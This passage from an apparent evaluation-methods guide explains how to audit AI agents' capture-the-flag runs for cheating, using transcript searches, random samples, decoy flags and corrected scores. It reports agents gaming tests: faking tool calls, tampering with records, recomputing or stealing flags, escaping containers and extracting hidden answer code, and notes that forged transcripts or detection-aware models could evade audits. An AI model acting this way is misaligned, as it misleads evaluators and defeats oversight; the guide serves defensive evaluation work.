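Averaging the confidence ratings could hide some cases. If one model rates a case 10 and the other two rate it 2, the average is 4.7, which is below CAISI's threshold. That threshold is reasonable for published statistics, but an evaluator auditing her own scores should have a person read any run that even one model rates highly.

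### Very long transcripts

The July investigation tested this kind of search on much longer transcripts. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for twelve behaviours, such as deceiving humans or tampering with the record, and ran a separate search for each behaviour. They divided the transcripts into context windows, the stretches of text a model handles at one time. For each window, GPT-5.6 Sol listed the most relevant entries and rated them from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest. The six-day investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits.

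The searches still missed important behaviour. An early search for deception didn't detect that agents had faked tool calls, so the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues discovered this in follow-up work and added a search for tampering, which led them to 96 transcripts with faked calls. Even that search missed several known cases, including one by PHASEONE10841, the agent that had started the message board. The researchers think this was mainly because the faking was complex and happened in background processes, which the model had trouble following.

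A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten hits, but only three to six were real. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. People had trouble checking this work because the agents wrote well over a thousand pages.

Dividing a transcript into windows can also separate the evidence. An agent might compute a flag in one window and submit it in another, and neither window would look suspicious alone. Giving a model the whole transcript at once isn't a good solution either, since Dubois and colleagues note that models often overlook material in the middle of long texts. If the simple checks have already found where the flag first appeared, the evaluator can give the model that passage together with the submission.

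Dubois and colleagues also advise making the model cite the passage that supports each finding, because models sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. If the model has to quote the passage exactly, a program can check whether the quote appears in the transcript.

### Reading the hits and a random sample

The reviewer of a flagged run should decide whether the agent cheated, found an exposed flag without breaking a rule, or solved the task honestly. Message numbers save the reviewer a lot of time. A reviewer who knows that the tool flagged a run may expect to find cheating. To reduce this bias, the evaluator can mix in unflagged runs without saying which are which. CAISI stores its reviewers' decisions so it can test later versions of the tool against them.

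Reviewers should also compare runs of the same task. For each challenge, Milner and colleagues combine the ways agents solved it into a profile that shows how much success depended on the intended skill. If most agents passed using the same shortcut, the evaluator needs to fix the task as well as correct the scores.

Reading a random sample of the unflagged runs allows the evaluator to estimate the catch rate. Suppose a benchmark produces 3,000 passes. The tool flags 300 of them, and people confirm that 216 were cheated. They then read 200 of the 2,700 unflagged passes and find four more cheated runs. That is 2% of the sample, which suggests that the tool missed about 54 runs altogether:

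catch rate = 216 / (216 + 54) = 80%

Four cases are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the share of cheated runs among the unflagged passes is about 0.5% to 5%, so the catch rate could be from 61% to 94%. Even if a sample of 100 runs had shown no cheating, up to 3% of the unflagged passes could still have been cheated. The estimate also counts only cheating that a person can recognise, so a well-forged transcript would get past both the tool and the person reviewing the sample.

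### Decoy flags

A decoy flag looks like a real flag, but only an agent that had recomputed or stolen an answer would submit it. Abdelnabi and colleagues similarly propose hiding random values, known as canary tokens, in parts of the environment that an honest agent has no reason to see. If an agent reproduced one, the evaluator would no longer trust its score. Researchers already plant such values in datasets to find out whether a model has trained on them.

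No published evaluation of AI capabilities appears to use decoy flags, so they are only a proposal for now. *Don't Block — Bifurcate* (Fetahaj, Shala and Rexha) describes a related method for hacking contests meant for humans. The contest server tries to distinguish people from automated players and gives the automated ones a planted flag, which it records as a wrong answer. This detects players who shouldn't be in the contest, whereas an evaluator wants to know how an agent obtained its answer.

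Catching recomputed flags would take very little work. If a benchmark used to derive its flags from a published seed and now draws them at random, the old formula is probably still online, and the grader can keep a list of the flags it would produce. Since those values aren't stored anywhere the agent can reach, an agent that submits one has almost certainly computed it.

To catch theft, the evaluator can put a different random decoy flag in each off-limits place, such as the grader's storage or the server that supplies software packages. If an agent submits one, its value shows which barrier failed. She shouldn't put decoys in the agent's workspace or the target, because honest agents search both for anything that looks like a flag, so the dummy flag in Cybench's source files wouldn't work as a decoy.

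Decoys catch only agents that submit them. Many of the July agents had access to a computed flag but held back from using it, which left the grader nothing to match. Decoys could still provide a second estimate of the transcript search's catch rate. If ten runs submit decoys and the search flags six of them without access to the decoy results, its catch rate for that kind of cheating is about 60%.

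### Correcting the score

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and returns the correct flag on 30. An audit known to catch 80% of cheated runs confirms that 8 of the 30 were cheated. If the audit raises no false alarms, an estimated 8 / 0.8 = 10 runs were cheated, which leaves about 20 real passes.

In general, with *F* correct flags, *c* confirmed cheated runs and a catch rate of *s*,

real passes = *F* − *c* / *s*.

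| Catch rate | Estimated cheated runs | Estimated real passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 22 |
| 80% | 10 | 20 |
| 50% | 16 | 14 |
| 27% | 30 | 0 |

If the audit catches only half of the cheated runs, the score falls from 30% to 14%. Removing just the eight confirmed runs would give 22%, which is right only if the audit catches every cheated run.

The catch rate is an estimate. If the 80% came from a test in which the audit caught eight of ten planted cheats, the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 97%, and the number of real passes could be from 12 to 22. Accounting for false alarms would raise the estimate of real passes. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 5% of honest passes as cheated, the estimate at an 80% catch rate would be about 9 cheated runs and 21 real passes.

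The correction estimates a total but doesn't identify the cheated runs that the audit missed. It can also mislead when the evaluator compares models. Two models might each have 30 correct flags and 8 confirmed cheated runs, but if the second hides its cheating better, the audit may catch 80% of the first model's cheating and only 50% of the second's. Applying one catch rate to both would make the second look better than it is. METR (2026) similarly says it might become more concerned if future models show much less bad behaviour, because the models may have learned to avoid detection.

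### Failure, discard or success

The evaluator also has to decide how to score a run she knows was cheated. METR faced this decision in June 2026, when it measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

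The table gives METR's results next to those for the invented agent, counting only its eight confirmed cheated runs.

| Cheated runs count as | Invented agent | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 22 of 100 (22%) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 22 of 92 (24%) | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | 30 of 100 (30%) | Over 270 hours | Not given |

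METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Its standard method counts cheated runs as failures. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, which is why the middle interval is so wide. Counting them as successes gave a result far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors.

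Counting cheated runs as failures is the safest choice if the score is meant to measure what an agent has demonstrated. But it can understate a dangerous capability, because an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task honestly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A reader who saw only that figure might underestimate the model.

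If cheated runs count as successes, the score no longer measures only the skill the benchmark is meant to test. An agent that computes a flag from a published seed hasn't shown that it can exploit the target. Some cheating takes hacking skill, as when the July agents broke out of their containers, but not the skill being tested. An evaluator should report a sandbox escape as a serious finding of its own, because adding it to the number of exploited targets would hide it.

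Discarding cheated runs can bias the score, because it removes the tasks on which the agent cheated, which may well be the hardest ones. It also scores each model on a different set of tasks. CAISI suggests finding and discarding these runs by hand when cheating is rare, and having a model judge mark them as failures when it is common. These methods are sensible for routine comparisons, but METR's results show that neither is enough when cheating affects many of the most informative tasks.

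When there is time, it is better to close the loophole and rerun those tasks. *CTFusion* compares D-CIPHER with a version designed to rule out cheating, allowing three attempts per problem. The share of problems solved fell from 14.44% to 9.44% with GPT-4.1 and from 12.78% to 10.00% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 dropped from first to second, although the final gap is too small to mean much.

If a rerun isn't possible, the evaluator can report a range. In the worked example with an 80% catch rate, the agent had 20 real passes and about 10 cheated ones. Without cheating, it would have scored 20% if it could have solved none of the cheated tasks and 30% if it could have solved all of them. For a decision about releasing a model, the upper end matters more, because underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it.

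### What to disclose

A report on a capture-the-flag evaluation should include:

1. The number of runs, correct flags and confirmed cheated runs for each model.
2. The score with cheated runs counted as failures, discarded and counted as successes, with a clear statement of which is the main result.
3. The definition of cheating, including how the evaluator treated exposed flags and unintended routes.
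4. The exact instructions, time limit and network access. METR believes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. CAISI learned only by reading other evaluators' transcripts that they had run SWE-bench Verified offline while it had left the internet on.
5. How the software generates flags, which checks it ran, and any difference from the published grader.
6. How the audit worked, including the models used, the number of runs people read, the results of the random sample and the estimated catch rate.
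7. The transcripts, or a representative subset if some tasks must stay private. Public logs on SWE-bench's leaderboard let outsiders work out how much the leaked Git history had affected the results.
8. Who could change or block the report. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, and METR disclosed this while stating that the review had not changed its conclusions.

For the invented agent, the main result could read: "The agent returned the correct flag on 30 of 100 tasks. Reviewers confirmed cheating on 8 of those 30. In tests, the audit caught 8 of 10 planted cheats, so the best estimate is 20 real passes, with a plausible range of 12 to 22. The score is 22% if the confirmed cheated runs count as failures, 24% if they are discarded and 30% if they count as successes."
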